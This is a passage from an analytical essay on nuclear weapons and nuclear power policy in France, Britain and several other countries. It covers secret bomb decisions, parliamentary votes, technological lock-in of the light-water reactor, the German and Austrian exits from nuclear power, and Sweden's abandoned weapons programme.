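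Pelopidas replies that the argument assumes no other catastrophe, such as a nuclear accident or a distant nuclear war, will make the fear of invasion irrelevant first. It also assumes that nuclear weapons are both necessary and sufficient to stop an invader. He doubts all three assumptions. A Russian army would have to cross much of Europe to reach France, and it would face NATO's forces and American nuclear weapons on the way. Norway and Denmark were also occupied in the Second World War, and they are closer to Russia. Both chose not to build or host nuclear weapons, and Russia has not invaded either.

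Norway and Denmark show that a country can remember an occupation and still refuse the bomb. But both belong to NATO and rely on American protection, which French leaders learned to distrust. Heuser's argument also doesn't require the bomb to be certain to work. A French government could reasonably want it even if it only made invasion somewhat less likely, provided that this benefit outweighed the added risk of accidents and nuclear war. Neither side can calculate that balance with confidence, which supports Pelopidas's more modest claim that keeping the bomb is a choice between risks.

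Grégoire Mallard, a sociologist in Geneva, doubts that checking facts is the right approach to the subject. In the roundtable by Maguire and colleagues, he compares French beliefs about the bomb to ancient myths. People tell myths partly to hold a community together, so proving that a myth is false may not make anyone give it up. On his account, the bomb helped restore French pride after defeats in Vietnam and Algeria, and it still gives France standing in Europe. Proving that the early bombers could not reach Moscow does not weaken French attachment to the bomb for these reasons.

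Mallard also points to jobs, engineering skills and arms exports that depend on the nuclear industry. These are forms of lock-in. In a 2020 speech at the Le Creusot nuclear factory, for example, President Emmanuel Macron said that without civilian nuclear technology there would be no military nuclear technology.

Pelopidas answers that Mallard is asking for a different book, and that false claims about nuclear weapons are worth correcting because the press and the public still believe them. The two approaches are compatible. Correcting false claims will not replace a shipyard's orders or provide another source of national pride, but voters need the facts to judge whether jobs and pride are good enough reasons for having nuclear weapons.

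Mallard suggests having a randomly chosen group of citizens study the subject for several weeks and then make recommendations. Their conclusions would be better evidence of what an informed public wants than either kind of poll.

### Decisions since 2025

French presidents have long considered giving the arsenal a wider role in Europe. Mitterrand spoke of a European nuclear doctrine in 1992, and his successor, Jacques Chirac, proposed "concerted deterrence", as War on the Rocks recounts. Macron has taken the idea further. On 5 March 2025, with European governments worried about American protection, he announced a debate on using French deterrence to protect allies, but said the president would still decide whether to use the weapons. That July, France and Britain declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces. In March 2026, Macron ordered that the arsenal be enlarged and its size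 kept secret.

In the 2019 survey, only 3 per cent of French and British respondents accepted the use of nuclear weapons in response to an attack on an ally. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 may have changed many minds since, but Macron did not have to put the question to a vote, because a French president can change nuclear doctrine by making a speech.

Presidents have also used this power to cut the arsenal. France deactivated its land-based missiles in 1996, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. But it plans to replace its four missile submarines over the next two decades, and Pelopidas expects the new generation of weapons to remain in service until about 2090.

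Parliament can question ministers and refuse money. In 2023 it passed a military programme law for 2024 to 2030, which helps to pay for the new submarines and missiles. Deputies therefore had the direct vote that their predecessors missed in 1960, but it was on whether to continue a force that already existed. In 2012 the rapporteurs of the Senate's defence committee wrote that if France were designing its armed forces from scratch, it very probably would not include nuclear weapons. They wanted any consensus to rest on solid arguments rather than "a catechism that is merely repeated" (quoted by Calame). Because the number of warheads is now secret, deputies who approve the next budget cannot tell their constituents how many weapons it will pay for.

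## Britain: secret decisions and an industry that must be kept alive

Britain also decided in secret to build the bomb, but Beaumont (2021) writes in *Performing Nuclear Weapons* that mainstream politicians have contested it more there than in any other nuclear-armed state. By his account, Labour fought the elections of 1964, 1983 and 1987 on a promise to remove all nuclear weapons from British territory. It won in 1964 but kept the weapons, cutting only the planned number of missile submarines, from five to four.

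### What Parliament did not know

On 8 January 1947 Prime Minister Clement Attlee and five other ministers, meeting as a committee called GEN 163, decided to build an atomic bomb. The full cabinet did not discuss it. Attlee left out Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, the economic ministers, who had earlier objected to the cost. The physicist Patrick Blackett, who sat on the government's advisory committee, had argued to the government against the bomb. But the United States had ended wartime nuclear cooperation in 1946, and the ministers did not want to depend on an ally that might leave Europe.

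Parliament learned of the decision 16 months later, when the defence minister told an MP that Britain was developing atomic weapons. When the MP asked for more detail, he said he did not think giving it would be in the public interest. Winston Churchill, returning to office in 1951, was astonished to find that Attlee's government had spent about £100 million on the project without Parliament noticing. Beaumont points out that governments in those years told the public about nuclear decisions only after making them, and each later decision relied on people having accepted the earlier ones.

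Chevaline, an upgrade to the Polaris missiles on Britain's submarines, repeated the pattern in the 1970s. It added hardened warheads and decoys because officials feared that Soviet defences around Moscow could stop the existing missiles. A Conservative government started the work, and Labour continued it from 1974, although it had told voters that year that it had renounced a new generation of strategic nuclear weapons. MPs approved the money each year within larger defence totals, without knowing what it was for. In January 1980 the Conservative defence secretary, Francis Pym, finally told the Commons the project's name and its cost, about £1 billion. Keeping the decoys secret had a military purpose, but hiding the cost mainly shielded ministers from criticism, which in Labour's case would have come from their own party.

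### The votes of 2007 and 2016

In December 2006 Tony Blair's government published its plan to replace the submarines that carry Trident, the American-made missile that succeeded Polaris. The Commons voted on the plan on 14 March 2007. Labour's leaders imposed a three-line whip, the strictest instruction a party gives its MPs, and four Labour MPs resigned junior posts to vote against the plan. MPs first rejected, by 413 to 167, an amendment stating that the case for an early decision was not yet proven. They then approved the plan by 409 to 161, and the government needed Conservative votes to win.

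These MPs knew much more than their predecessors had in 1947, but less than Blair had promised them. The Commons Defence Committee complained beforehand that the government had failed to explain which decisions it had to make, or when, and had refused to take part in the committee's inquiry (Federation of American Scientists, *British Parliament Report Criticizes Government Refusal to Participate in Nuclear Deterrent Inquiry*).

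On 18 July 2016 the Commons approved building four new submarines by 472 votes to 117. Most Labour MPs voted in favour, though their leader, Jeremy Corbyn, voted against. The submarines are based in Scotland, where only one of the 59 MPs supported the plan. During the debate an MP asked Theresa May, who had been prime minister for five days, whether she was prepared to authorise a strike that could kill 100,000 people, and she said yes. Van Buuren's argument about candidates implies that a prime minister who was bluffing would have had to give the same answer.

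By then engineers had been working on the submarines for nine years. According to Dreadnought Alliance's *Progress*, the concept phase began in March 2007 and a five-year design phase in April 2011. Those phases had cost roughly £4 billion, but the budget for the submarines was £31 billion, with another £10 billion for contingencies, so a vote against them would still have saved most of the money.

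Time narrowed the options more than money did. The submarines in service dated from the 1990s, and no rival system could be ready before they wore out. A 2013 government review compared Trident with alternatives such as cruise missiles and found that a suitable new warhead would take too long to develop. The review did not examine disarmament, which needs no design work, so MPs could choose it as easily in 2016 as in 2007. But they could no longer choose a smaller or different nuclear force, which many people who disliked Trident might have settled for. The 2016 vote was a real choice between renewal and abolition, but both large parties in Parliament were officially committed to renewal.

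### Momentum

The American historian Thomas Hughes studied what scholars now call large technical systems, and his main example was the electricity grid. Such a system includes machines and the companies, laboratories, laws and trained people that make them work. People adjust these parts to one another, so changing one disturbs the rest. Britain's missile submarines fit this description too. They need reactors from Derby, hulls from Barrow-in-Furness, special steel from Sheffield, warheads from Berkshire, missiles from the United States, and the agreements of 1958 and 1963 under which Washington shares its nuclear technology.

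Hughes argued that such a system gathers momentum as it grows, with its equipment and people giving it mass and their goals giving it direction. In a 1969 article he described how the German chemical company BASF learned to make ammonia under high pressure and expanded production for the First World War. After the war, its engineers and plants needed work, so the company applied the same skills to methanol and then to making petrol from coal. The petrol was too expensive to sell without help, which gave the company a reason to seek support from the Nazi government.

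Momentum differs from lock-in as economists usually describe it, because it includes people who look for the next project. Hughes held that society shapes a young system more than the system shapes society, and that the balance shifts as the system matures. He thought a crisis or a determined effort could still change the course of a system with momentum.

### Submarine reactors and power stations

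Every British submarine now in service runs on a nuclear reactor, so the navy needs reactor engineers whether or not the country uses nuclear electricity. Cox, Johnstone and Stirling argue in *Understanding the Intensity of UK Policy Commitments to Nuclear Power* (2016) that this need helps explain why British governments have been so keen on nuclear power stations.

In 2016 Britain planned up to 16 gigawatts of new nuclear power, a larger share of its electricity than any other country with a liberalised energy market was planning. Yet it had Europe's best wind resource, its cheapest renewable projects had lower contract prices than the new Hinkley Point C reactors, and several of its earlier nuclear programmes had been expensive failures. Lobbying by a strong industry does not easily explain the plan, since Germany had a larger and much more successful reactor industry and still decided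 to close its reactors.

Cox and colleagues compare four explanations: the government's stated energy reasons, the entrenched interests of the nuclear power industry, the influence of particular people and their networks, and the wish to keep the ability to build nuclear submarines. They think all four play some part, but that nobody can fully understand the policy without considering the submarines. They describe a "deep incumbency complex", in which established interests in the civil industry, the military and the state support one another's commitments without anyone needing to direct them. They insist that this is not a conspiracy theory.

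Cox and colleagues' main test of their hypothesis covers 2003 to 2006. In 2003 the government called nuclear power "unattractive" in its energy white paper. By 2006 Blair was promising that it would be "back with a vengeance". If submarines mattered to energy policy, military pressure should be visible in that period, and they accept that its absence would have refuted their hypothesis.

Stirling and Johnstone found plenty of this evidence, which they summarise in The Conversation's *Military interests are pushing new nuclear power*, along with some from later years. They read a three-volume RAND Corporation study for the Ministry of Defence as effectively warning that submarines would become unaffordable if Britain gave up civil nuclear power. In 2007 an executive of the submarine builder BAE Systems wanted civil programmes to "mask" military costs. A secret 2014 ministry report, released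 under freedom of information law, showed how a shrinking civil industry erodes military skills. In 2017 the head of the ministry told MPs that the coming military work was "very definitely an opportunity here for the nation to grasp" in building up nuclear skills.

This is good evidence that the military side wanted a civil nuclear industry and said so repeatedly, but weaker evidence that ministers backed new power stations for that reason. The government was preparing to replace Trident between 2003 and 2006, so the submarine industry would have been lobbying hard in those years whatever happened to energy policy. North Sea gas was also running down, gas prices were rising, and ministers were increasingly worried about the climate. Finland, which has no nuclear navy, began building a large reactor in 2005. Cabinet or Treasury papers giving submarine skills as a reason for the change of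 policy would settle much of the argument.

In a presentation in Westminster, Stirling and Johnstone (2018) described military interests as a major factor but not the only one. They also estimated that electricity customers were subsidising the military nuclear industry by about £1,000 or more per household. Any such estimate depends on how much of the extra cost of nuclear electricity one attributes to military motives, which is the point in dispute.

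When journalists raised the connection, officials denied it. In January 2024, however, the government published a plan for nuclear power, *Civil nuclear* (2024). In it, the energy secretary wrote that the industry was crucial to national security, including defence, and that ministers were looking for ways to "align the two across government". Her department and the Ministry of Defence would work together on shared skills and supplies. A member of an official nuclear taskforce later told a UK Parliament committee that the taskforce's report on nuclear energy was also about keeping a stable deterrent.

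Officials now openly accept that the two industries depend on the same people and suppliers. They have not conceded that Britain builds nuclear power stations for the sake of its submarines, and the 2024 plan justifies the reactors by climate targets and energy security. Sharing a workforce may be sensible. But if ministers count the benefit to submarines when they approve a power station, they should publish an estimate of it. Otherwise, voters who compare nuclear power with wind on price and carbon are judging the policy without knowing part of its purpose.

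Britain has nuclear-powered submarines that carry only conventional weapons, and it plans to build up to 12 more. If it scrapped every warhead but kept those submarines, it would still need reactor engineers. This part of the lock-in therefore makes nuclear-powered submarines hard to give up, but it is a much weaker reason to keep the warheads.

### How a government keeps justifying the bomb

Besides jobs and skills, the official case for the weapons rests on deterrence. Ritchie (2016), in *Sustaining Trident*, calls the official message "nuclear absolutism", which holds that deterrence works, the weapons are safe and essential, and only an irresponsible person would consider giving them up. He thinks governments need to sound certain because they are asking a democracy to accept a system for killing enormous numbers of people, and public opinion might turn against it if they admitted how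 much was uncertain.

British leaders often call Trident an insurance policy. Blair's white paper argued that nobody could predict threats 20 to 50 years ahead, so Britain had to keep its weapons in case one appeared. Ritchie objects that insurance is a guarantee, which deterrence can never be. He also cites Argentina, which invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had nuclear weapons. This example is weak evidence against the official position that nuclear weapons deter only the most extreme attacks. The argument from uncertainty is too broad, since it would justify nuclear weapons for almost any country at any time.

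Beaumont asks how a state keeps its nuclear weapons for decades. Most scholars skip this question because they assume that no sensible government would give the weapons up. Beaumont compares how Margaret Thatcher's government defended buying Trident in the 1980s with how Labour defended renewing it after 2005. Because nobody can prove what deterrence has prevented, governments can credit the weapons with many benefits, but they also have to keep making the case for them. Thatcher, for instance, said that the deterrent had kept the peace and would go on preserving British independence.

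Beaumont studies what governments said and does not claim to know what ministers privately thought. Governments would have to repeat their arguments just as often if they were true. But his account suggests that the bomb is less naturalised in Britain than in France. Support for Trident has generally been around 50 per cent, though it varies greatly with the wording of the question, and MPs would not need a three-line whip to vote for it if everyone took it for granted.

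### The case for continuity

In August 2026 the government set out its case for keeping nuclear weapons in a booklet for MPs, *The UK's nuclear deterrent*. Russia has more than 4,000 usable warheads and has threatened to use them, and the government expects China to more than double its arsenal by 2035. Britain has cut its own forces to a single type of weapon, carried by four submarines, but other states did not follow its example. One submarine has been on patrol at all times since 1969, where a surprise attack is unlikely to reach it. Unlike France, Britain commits its weapons to the defence of NATO. A parliamentary committee of MPs and peers said in March 2026 that the British deterrent also helps limit the spread of nuclear weapons, presumably because allies under its protection have less reason to build their own.

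These are serious reasons, and someone can hold them without believing that nuclear weapons are permanent. The booklet commits Britain to a world without nuclear weapons "as soon as possible", but also to keeping its deterrent for as long as required. It gives no level of Russian or Chinese forces at which Britain would disarm, so a reader cannot tell when the deterrent would no longer be required.

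Defenders can also argue that continuing is easier to reverse than cancelling. A government can cancel a submarine in a year, whereas rebuilding a lost workforce could take decades. This is a good argument for keeping skills alive, but it is weaker if governments treat their predecessors' spending as settled and never consider cancelling.

The committee of MPs and peers also pointed out how much Britain depends on the United States in nuclear matters. The prime minister can order a launch without American permission, but the missiles come from an American programme. The argument that Britain needs its own bomb in case America abandons Europe is therefore an argument for a more independent force than Britain has now.

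Employment is now a large part of the official case. When Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced £8.4 billion for the new submarines in July 2026, he said that security was also about "who builds it, and who benefits from it", according to the Royal Navy's *£8.4bn injection into Dreadnoughts to carry nuclear deterrent programme into 2030s* (2026). A defence ministry spokesperson told Janes that the money was not new. The military nuclear programme supports about 47,000 jobs, more than a quarter of them in Barrow. Planned spending over the next four years averages almost £16 billion a year, or more than £330,000 for each of those jobs. The jobs are reason enough for a town such as Barrow to want the programme, but Britain could create work for less money, so the programme has to be justified by its effect on security.

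### Decisions since 2020

Recent governments have made large changes without a vote like the one in 2016. In 2010 ministers said that Britain would have no more than 225 warheads, and they later planned to cut that limit to 180 by the mid-2020s. In 2021 Boris Johnson's government raised the limit to 260 and stopped publishing the number of weapons. FAS's *British Defense Review Ends Nuclear Reductions Era* concluded that the stockpile had never fallen below 225, in which case the reduction that MPs had heard about for a decade had not begun. Kristensen and Korda do not think the stockpile grew in 2025, but they expect it to, and the secrecy will make any growth hard to confirm.

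The government confirmed in February 2020 that it would replace the warhead itself, after American officials had mentioned the plan in public. Britain is developing the new warhead, called Astraea, in parallel with an American one. Ministers have assigned £13 billion to warheads for the four years to 2030.

The decision on aircraft was even faster. According to *UK Reintroducing Air-launched Tactical Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a defence review recommended on 2 June 2025 that Britain start discussing with the United States and NATO whether a larger role in NATO's nuclear mission would be useful and feasible. On 24 June the government announced that it would buy 12 F-35A aircraft, which can carry American nuclear bombs and will give the Royal Air Force its first nuclear role since 1998. A minister told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the bombs would stay under American custody and control,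 according to Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026). The purchase therefore does not add to Britain's own arsenal, but British pilots may one day carry out a nuclear attack that needs an American president's consent.

Parliament still approves the budget, which is rising quickly. In *The Defence Investment Plan* of June 2026, the government allotted £63.6 billion over four years to its military nuclear programme and expected it to take 20 to 25 per cent of defence spending. The sum includes the conventionally armed submarines, so it overstates the cost of the deterrent. MPs cannot easily work out how much the deterrent alone costs. West reports in *MPs press for scrutiny of rising nuclear spending* that the Commons Public Accounts Committee complained that published information on most of the programme was "too vague" for Parliament to challenge, and that its chair spoke of a "ratchet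 effect".

The government has agreed to seek a new Commons committee to examine this spending, whose members the prime minister would appoint. This would be an improvement, since they could presumably see figures that other MPs cannot. But the announcement, *Parliamentary scrutiny of the Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2026), gives the committee's purpose as sustaining long-term support for the deterrent by reassuring the public that the money is well spent. Such a committee could ask whether a submarine costs too much but would probably not ask whether Britain needs it.

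The first of the new submarines will enter service in the early 2030s, but officials will start defining their replacements before the next general election. UK Defence Journal's *UK starts defining Dreadnought successor this Parliament* presents the early start as a lesson the submarine industry learned after orders stopped in the 1990s. The industry lost skilled workers, then built its next submarines late and over budget.

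## Nuclear reactors: how one design won and how some countries left

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use a type of reactor that the US Navy developed for submarines. In this light-water reactor, ordinary water carries heat away from the uranium fuel and slows the neutrons that split its atoms. Engineers in the 1950s had several other designs that worked, and some experts still think the world settled on the wrong one. Economists have used this history to argue that a technology can dominate a market because it got ahead early, even if it wasn't the best available.

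### How a market tips

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) imagined two new designs, A and B, and a long line of buyers. Each buyer must choose a design when an old machine wears out, without waiting to see what others do. Half the buyers (type R) prefer A, the other half (type S) prefer B, and they arrive in random order.

Suppose a type R buyer values design A at 10 and design B at 8, and a type S buyer values them the other way round. Each sale of a design adds 1 to its value for later buyers, because its makers learn from experience. At first all buyers choose their favourite, and the lead changes by chance. But if A has sold three units and B none, A is worth 11 to a type S buyer and B only 10, so type S buyers choose A too. Once A is more than two sales ahead, every buyer chooses it and its lead keeps growing.

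The first few sales therefore matter a great deal. Before any sales, each design has an even chance of taking the market. If the first buyer happens to be of type R, A's chance rises to two in three, and if the second is too, it rises to five in six. On average, the market locks in after nine sales, assuming that buyers who see no difference stick with their favourite. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, proved that such a market always locks in eventually. Slower learning only delays lock-in. In Puffert's version in *Path Dependence*, a design gains 1 for every ten sales, so the lead has to exceed 20 sales, and the market would typically stay open for several hundred.

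Neither design is better in this example, since half the buyers prefer each. Arthur used a second example, in which all buyers have the same tastes, to show that a worse design can win. A starts at 10 and gains 1 for every ten sales, while B starts at 4 and gains 3 for every ten. The first buyer takes A, which makes A more attractive to later buyers, and nobody ever tries B. A hundred buyers of A get a total value of 1,450, while a hundred buyers of B would have got 1,750. The worse design wins here not by chance but because each buyer considers only what the designs are worth at the time.

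A small subsidy could tip the market toward B at the start, but a later one would have to be large enough to offset all of A's accumulated gains. This is the Collingridge dilemma again, since nobody knows at the start which design to subsidize.

### From submarines to power stations

In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Robin Cowan (1990) applied this theory to the light-water reactor. Cowan argues that this design dominates the market, although experts consider it inferior to others, largely because the US Navy adopted it early and developed it heavily.

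In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed more likely to dominate than the light-water design, which later won. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, governments built the first reactors mainly to make plutonium for bombs. Gas-cooled reactors and those using heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, suited that purpose because operators could change the fuel without shutting the reactor down. Both could also run on natural uranium, while light-water reactors needed enriched uranium, which few countries could make.

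The navy wanted a reactor to drive submarines, and Rear Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran its reactor programme, strongly favoured pressurised light water. The main alternative, cooled by liquid sodium, promised better performance but proved unreliable in the submarine USS Seawolf. Rickover's choice was reasonable for the navy, and was an accident only from the point of view of electricity companies, whose reactors did not need to fit inside a submarine.

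When the American government wanted to show the world a peaceful use of the atom, the light-water reactor was the design it had ready. Rickover's organisation supervised the first full-scale American nuclear power station, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957 with a reactor that grew out of plans for an aircraft carrier. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse, which had both built reactors for the navy, offered complete power stations at a fixed price. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) reports that they lost heavily on 14 of these stations. But the low prices led other electricity companies to underestimate the cost of nuclear power, and many ordered stations without a price guarantee. These companies placed most of their orders before anyone had real figures on what the earliest stations cost to build and run.

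In Arthur's model, each sale improves the design. The early American sales also made light water look cheaper than it was, which attracted buyers just as well as actual improvements did.

Government help brought the design to Europe. In 1958 the United States agreed to provide loans, research money and enriched fuel for American-type reactors in the countries of Euratom, the European atomic energy community. France had its own gas-cooled design but gave it up in 1969 and then built its large fleet under an American licence. Britain stayed with gas cooling for much longer, and Canada still uses heavy water, so the American design never took over the market as completely as the winning technology does in Arthur's model.

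### Was the winner worse?

The American economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often get stuck with a bad technology. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they accept that early choices can have lasting effects. But they think a choice that turned out badly is evidence of market failure only if someone could have known better at the time and had a practical way to change the result. They write that nobody has convincingly documented such an error persisting in a market.

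They have good reason to expect this, because the owner of a better design can sell it below cost at first and recover the money later, and buyers can look ahead too. Sony's Betamax video recorder had a lead of about two years in the United States, but the rival VHS format overtook it within months because VHS tapes recorded for longer.

Liebowitz and Margolis mention nuclear power plants among the alleged cases of lock-in but don't examine them. Their objection has some force there, because it is hard to show that light water was the worse choice. Nuclear Engineering International criticises it for using uranium inefficiently and for its waste, but electricity companies also care about cost and reliability, and the rivals have a mixed record on both. Canada's heavy-water reactors have worked well for decades, but Dungeness B, a British gas-cooled station begun in 1965, first supplied electricity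 in 1983. The rivals might have done better with as much money and practice as light water received, but nobody can test that now. Buyers in the 1960s also lacked the cost figures to know which design would be cheapest in the long run, which supports Liebowitz and Margolis's objection.

But their argument relies on market competition, and governments made many of the decisive choices about reactors. In their encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) limit their claim to private markets and accept that bad outcomes may last where a state or an army controls the proceeds. The entry does not cover reactors, but a navy chose light water and governments subsidised it. Even selling below cost, which in their account should help the better design, helped the one that already had a military head start.

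The history is therefore better evidence for Cowan's claim that a head start decided the outcome than for the claim that light water is inferior. That is enough to show that a technology's dominance doesn't prove there was no alternative.

Arthur's model explains countries' choice of reactor, but not whether they had to keep buying reactors. Nuclear Engineering International observes that accidents did not lead governments or electricity companies to push for other designs. It predicts that a loss of confidence in light-water reactors would end nuclear power altogether rather than lead to a switch to another design.

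### Austria's unopened plant

Austria finished its first nuclear power station, a light-water plant at Zwentendorf on the Danube, in 1978. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky faced growing protests and put the opening to a referendum on 5 November. Opponents won by 50.5 per cent to 49.5, or fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million. In December parliament banned the use of nuclear fission for electricity, and the plant has never run.

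Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost the vote, which gave some conservatives who had nothing against nuclear power a reason to vote no. The margin was so narrow that these voters may have decided the result. Kreisky stayed in office and won the next election with a larger majority.

The plant had cost about 5 billion schillings to build. Its owners kept it ready for operation until 1985 in the hope that politicians would change their minds, and the total cost is usually estimated at around €1 billion. Austria also built a coal-fired power station nearby, at Dürnrohr, which added to air pollution. The country could bear the expense and the pollution fairly easily because its rivers supplied most of its electricity and it did not yet depend on the reactor.

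The construction money was a sunk cost. Nobody could recover it whichever way the vote went, so strictly speaking it should not have affected the decision. But it had paid for a plant that would be cheap to run, and giving that up was a real loss. Suppose a plant costs 5 billion to build and 2 billion to run over its lifetime, and produces electricity worth 8 billion. A country that refuses the plant before construction gives up a net gain of 1 billion, but one that refuses it after construction gives up 6 billion, because only the running costs remain to be paid. Refusal is still possible then, but it is six times as expensive, so a government that wants voters to have a free choice should ask them before it builds.

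### Germany's slow exit

In 1975 Hans Filbinger, premier of the West German state of Baden-Württemberg, declared that there was "no realistic alternative to nuclear energy". Protesters had occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl. According to *Generating post-modernity* (2021), Filbinger warned that without the reactor, the first lights in the state would go out by the end of the decade. The Wyhl reactor was never built, and the blackouts he predicted did not happen, though the state did get other reactors.

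Opponents of nuclear power also thought that adopting it would be practically irreversible, which was one reason they considered it so urgent to stop the reactors. Both sides were wrong in Germany, which later shut down its reactors.

French and German activists worked together along the Rhine in the 1970s, so protest alone doesn't explain why their countries' nuclear policies diverged. France now gets about 65 per cent of its electricity from reactors, according to Antena 3's *Țările europene iau în calcul reactoarele modulare mici ca soluție*. German opponents had an easier route into government. Proportional representation helped the Green Party enter the national parliament in 1983, and it joined a governing coalition in 1998. In 2000 that government agreed with the electricity companies to limit how much more electricity each reactor could produce, and it made the agreement law in 2002.

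Angela Merkel's government extended the operating lives of Germany's reactors in 2010, then reversed itself after the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011. Eight of the 17 reactors closed almost at once, and parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close the rest by the end of 2022. The loss of Russian gas delayed the last three closures until 15 April 2023.

Germany's long timetable reduced the cost of leaving nuclear power. Puffert calls durable equipment the most trivial source of path dependence, because its influence ends when the equipment wears out. The last three German reactors had run for more than 30 years, so their owners had decades to recover their investment. The sudden changes of 2010 and 2011 were more expensive. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion for electricity they could no longer sell and for investments they had made expecting their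 reactors to run longer.

The cost to the public was probably much higher than that. In 2019 the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated it at about $12 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution as coal replaced nuclear power. The estimate depends on the monetary value they assigned to a life. It also depends on the order of closures. Germany shut reactors while it was still burning a lot of coal, and closing the coal plants first would have avoided many of these deaths.

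Dependence on gas also exposed Germany to price shocks. In spring 2026, while Iran was blocking energy exports through the Strait of Hormuz, German electricity for delivery the following month cost five times as much as French electricity. Wind and solar power can also protect against such a shock. Antena 3 reports that Spain, which has invested heavily in both, could expect prices about half as high as Italy's for the rest of the year, though Spain still has reactors.

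### Coming back

Several European governments have since reconsidered their opposition to nuclear power. Belgium repealed its 2003 phase-out law in May 2025, and in the same month Denmark began examining whether to end its 40-year ban, according to Mondaq's *EU Nuclear*. ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Italian Senate gave final approval to a law reopening the way for reactors. Italian voters had rejected nuclear power in referendums in 1987 and 2011, according to EUalive's *Italy clears path for nuclear comeback amid row over costs and timelines* (2026).

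In March 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called Europe's retreat from nuclear power a "strategic mistake". She had been a minister in the German government that decided in 2011 to abandon nuclear power. Also in March, Magyar Nemzet's *Brüsszel hátraarcot csinált* (2026) still counted Germany, Austria, Luxembourg, Portugal and Spain as opponents of nuclear power. By December, pro-nuclear parties were on course to lead in Spain, and Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) treated Germany as the big open question.

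The change has gone much further in law than in construction. Mondaq reports that the European Commission expects EU nuclear capacity to grow from 98 gigawatts in 2025 to only 109 in 2050, and that capacity could fall below 70 gigawatts if plans to keep old reactors running fail. Most of the new plants would not open before the second half of the 2030s. Returning to nuclear power is also harder for a country that has closed all its reactors. Belgium still has working reactors whose lives it can extend, whereas Italy closed its last ones in 1990 and has to start again.

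In March 2026, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said of his country's nuclear exit, "This decision is irreversible. I regret it," according to a report by the German portal NiUS that Sega quotes in *ЕС се връща към атомната енергия*. People once spoke of nuclear power itself in such terms. A German parliament could still allow new reactors, though Merz may be right about the old ones, which their owners have been taking apart. To call the whole exit irreversible is to treat something expensive as impossible, and people can make that mistake about giving up a technology as easily as about keeping one.

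Demand from data centres has already changed the decision to close one American reactor. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from a reactor at Three Mile Island, next to the one that partly melted down in 1979. The plant had closed in 2019 because it was losing money, and the contract gave its owner a reason to restart it. A closed reactor can be restarted only while most of its equipment is still in place.

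Swiss voters will get to reconsider their own ban on new reactors. They approved it in 2017 but allowed existing reactors to run for as long as they were safe. In June 2026 parliament voted to lift the ban, and the question will go to a nationwide vote, as Dönmez (2026) reports in *Swiss parliament backs lifting ban on new nuclear power plants*. Because the ban has prevented new construction, they will vote before anyone has spent billions on a new plant.

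## Sweden, Switzerland and South Africa: refusing the bomb and giving it up

Cheap American fuel for light-water reactors also helped to end Sweden's nuclear weapons programme. In the 1950s Sweden planned to generate electricity in heavy-water reactors that could also produce plutonium for a bomb. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) describes a 1949 agreement under which the military's research institute, FOA, would study the weapon and a government-controlled company would build the reactors. The reactors would run on natural uranium, because the United States would not export fuel for making bombs. FOA's scientists aimed to produce 100 tactical weapons, which the military wanted mainly for use against an invading army.

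In *Sweden and the Bomb*, Jonter (2001) concludes from declassified files that by 1955 Sweden was able to start preparing to make a weapon, two years earlier than scholars had thought. When Sweden gave up its weapon plans in 1968, it still had no plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel, no secure supply of heavy water and no aircraft ready to carry a bomb.

### Sweden's long postponement

Until 1954 only a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists knew about the plans. That year the commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for Swedish nuclear weapons, and the political parties had to take positions. The Conservatives were in favour, and the Liberals leaned that way without committing themselves. Prime Minister Tage Erlander, a Social Democrat who had studied physics and discussed nuclear research with Niels Bohr, also favoured the bomb at first, but his party was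 split. The party's women's federation, led by Inga Thorsson, became its strongest opponent.

In February 1956 Erlander persuaded his party's board to put off the decision until 1958. He argued that Sweden did not yet know enough about making the weapon and should not complicate the disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Thorsson and a cabinet minister, Ulla Lindström, left the meeting in protest.

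By 1958 the scientists were confident that they could build a bomb, so Erlander could no longer say he didn't know whether it was possible. His government drew up two research programmes, one in case parliament approved a bomb and the other in case it refused. The second, called protection research, would study how to defend the country against a nuclear attack. In July parliament funded only protection research and left open whether to build a bomb.

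FOA continued to study weapon design and estimate costs. Jonter concludes that the government used the term "protection research" to avoid criticism, and that FOA went beyond its permitted limits at least a couple of times. Anders Fröman, a former FOA scientist who helped declassify the files, disagreed with this part of the analysis. The limits were vague, and the government said nobody could draw a clear line between research on protecting against a bomb and research on designing one.

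Meanwhile the opposition grew. In 1958, 21 well-known writers, academics and church leaders signed a petition that led to a campaign group, the Action Network Against Swedish Nuclear Weapons. The group sent prominent speakers to debates around the country and barred communists from speaking for it, so that its critics could not dismiss it as a Soviet front. Unions, churches and temperance societies also came out against the bomb. Swedish newspapers and magazines published nearly 3,000 articles on the question between 1954 and 1959. A second group, the Swedish Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, was active from 1961 to 1967 and refused to side with either East or West, according to Gustafsson and Ericsson's *The Swedish Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, 1961–1967* (2025).

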